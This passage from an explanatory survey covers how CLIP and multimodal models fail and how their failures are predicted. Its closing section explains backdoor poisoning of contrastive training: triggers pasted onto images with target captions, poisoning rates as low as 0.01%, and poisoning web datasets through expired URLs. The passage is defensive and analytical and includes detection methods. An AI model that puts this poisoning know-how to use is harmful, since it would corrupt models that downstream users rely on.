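FailSAE can also help undo some attacks. If it flags an image as attacked, it covers one region at a time and checks whether the predicted chance of a correct answer rises. If it finds such a region, CLIP classifies the image again with that region covered. This corrected 81.2% of the errors that patches caused on ImageNet. The method can't undo perturbations spread over the whole image, because no single region contains them.

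### Searching for types of failure

A developer who knows the types of failure in advance might not need to know which images will fail. In their 2026 audit, Jia and colleagues search for these types automatically by generating pictures, such as green dogs and foggy scenes. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) instead look inside the model.

They trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on the output of CLIP's last layer. For each feature $j$, they estimated how much it contributes to the similarity $y$ between an image and a label:

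$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the feature's activity, and the derivative measures how much the similarity changes when that activity changes slightly. Next, they calculated each feature's average contribution $\mu_j$ on training images that really belong to the label's category, and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$. They then looked at images from other categories that CLIP matched strongly to the label, and flagged a feature if

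$$\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

A feature is flagged if it contributes far more to the match on an image wrongly matched to the label than it normally does on correct ones. For example, if the label "crane" refers to the bird, a feature for construction machinery should contribute almost nothing on pictures of birds. If it contributes a lot on a picture of a building site, CLIP has matched the other meaning of the word.

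Dreyer and colleagues inspected the flagged features by hand and found over 220 failure cases, which fell into four recurrent groups. These were words with several meanings, such as "crane"; compound names such as "Egyptian cat", where CLIP may respond to only one of the words; text in the image; and misleading visual cues associated with a category. Larger CLIP models handled the cases better. Fuller prompts helped most with text in the image, while a template such as "an image of" helped less with words that have two meanings.

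Two of the four groups arise from the label's wording, and a user could check for those without any images by looking for labels with a second meaning. The list therefore helps predict types of failure, but not how often they will occur. For example, how often "crane" causes an error depends on how many of the user's pictures show building sites. The search can find only failures that occur in the images supplied to it, here ImageNet's, and a person still has to decide which flagged features are a problem.

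Dreyer and colleagues used the same method to find a dangerous shortcut in a medical classifier. They had fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions, to separate melanomas from other lesions. A red hue in the background was among the most influential features, and it counted as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the images, which an ordinary test would not do, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

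Once they knew about the shortcut, they reduced the classifier's reliance on it by retraining the classifier on embeddings with random amounts of the red feature added. Adding red then lowered its accuracy on melanomas by about 5 points instead of 21. The error came from the added classifier as much as from CLIP, since in their ImageNet tests zero-shot CLIP was less prone to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers were.

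### Failures that different models share

The best evidence that failures are predictable comes from larger vision-language models. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku 17,056 multiple-choice questions about photographs. They asked each question three times and counted a model as failing only if all three of its answers were wrong.

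The models' errors overlapped. In each pair of models, both failed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one failed. If two models each failed 20% of the questions independently, that share would be 11%. Hou and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the errors into 12 types, such as counting, spatial relations and reading text. When two models failed the same question, GPT-5 assigned both errors to the same type 71% to 76% of the time.

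They then tried to predict the errors without looking at the models' answers. They gave each photograph and question to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and trained a classifier on that model's internal state and signs of its uncertainty. The last column of the table shows how often the classifier's two best guesses included the true type of error.

| Model | AUROC | Flagged questions that it failed | Failures flagged | Type in top two |
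|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 79% | 41% | 76% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 81% | 36% | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 79% | 25% | 67% | 78% |

A model from one company can therefore give useful warnings about models from three others, so the failures are not arbitrary. Hou and colleagues also put the warnings to practical use by training the small model to write a short hint about the visual evidence that a question depends on. The hints raised the three models' accuracy by 3.8 to 7.7 points, and by 3.3 to 11.5 points on three other sets of questions without retraining. They also helped six models that were not used in the training.

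These results are strong evidence that such failures have a pattern, but individual failures remain quite uncertain. An AUROC of about 80% is close to that of CLIP's own confidence on ImageNet, and the models did not fail most of the flagged questions. Some of the overlap may come from questions whose official answer is ambiguous or wrong, since every good model would fail those. The agreement on types is also less impressive if a few types account for most errors. For GPT-5 Nano, the classifier's first guess at the type was right 66% of the time, but its accuracy was only 31% when each type counted equally.

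Hou and colleagues did not test CLIP, but CLIP models probably share types of failure because they are trained in much the same way. The CounterAnimal photographs that were hard for one CLIP model were usually harder for others too, and written words mislead nearly every well-trained CLIP model. A developer can reasonably assume that a new CLIP model will have trouble with negation, misleading labels and rare concepts.

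Predictions of single errors are much less likely to carry over, because CLIP's answer depends on the user's list of labels and the gaps in CounterAnimal varied greatly between models. In the closest test on CLIP itself, Lafon and colleagues trained a predictor on image embeddings alone, using web images, and applied it to 12 other datasets. Its average FPR95 was 89.1%, close to the 95% that random scores would give. The retraining experiments showed that similarity to the training images gives some warning, but few users can measure it.

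### Backdoors in the training data

All these methods depend on errors someone has already seen, or on signs that resemble them. An attacker can plant a failure, called a backdoor, during training so that it appears only when an image contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patterned square. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) showed that CLIP-style training is very vulnerable to backdoors.

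The attacker pastes the trigger onto a variety of pictures and gives them captions that name the target, such as "basketball". The picture-caption pairs have little else in common. The contrastive loss pulls each picture toward its caption, so the model learns to match the trigger with "basketball". It will then tend to label any picture with the trigger as a basketball.

Carlini and Terzis needed to control only 0.01% of the training data, or 300 of the 3 million pairs in the Conceptual Captions collection. Making a model misclassify one particular picture took only about three pairs in 3 million. At OpenAI's scale, 0.01% would be 40,000 pairs. An attacker could control that many pairs in a large public dataset because such datasets are usually lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls the picture that later users download from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training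 Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that someone could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for about $60.

Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger, and the model's accuracy on them is about the same as it would be without the backdoor. A failure predictor trained on the model's known errors would have no examples of errors caused by the trigger. The tester would have to guess the trigger, and almost any pattern could be one.

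Checking the training data offers a better chance of detecting backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), Huang and colleagues, who also developed X-Transfer, found that poisoned pairs have far fewer close neighbours than normal pairs in the embeddings of a model trained on them. Standard methods for finding outliers could therefore identify them, and cleaning a collection of 3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four graphics processors. The search also found a backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions data that nobody seems to have planted, and a popular OpenCLIP model had learned it. Users of OpenAI's models cannot run this check because the training data is private.
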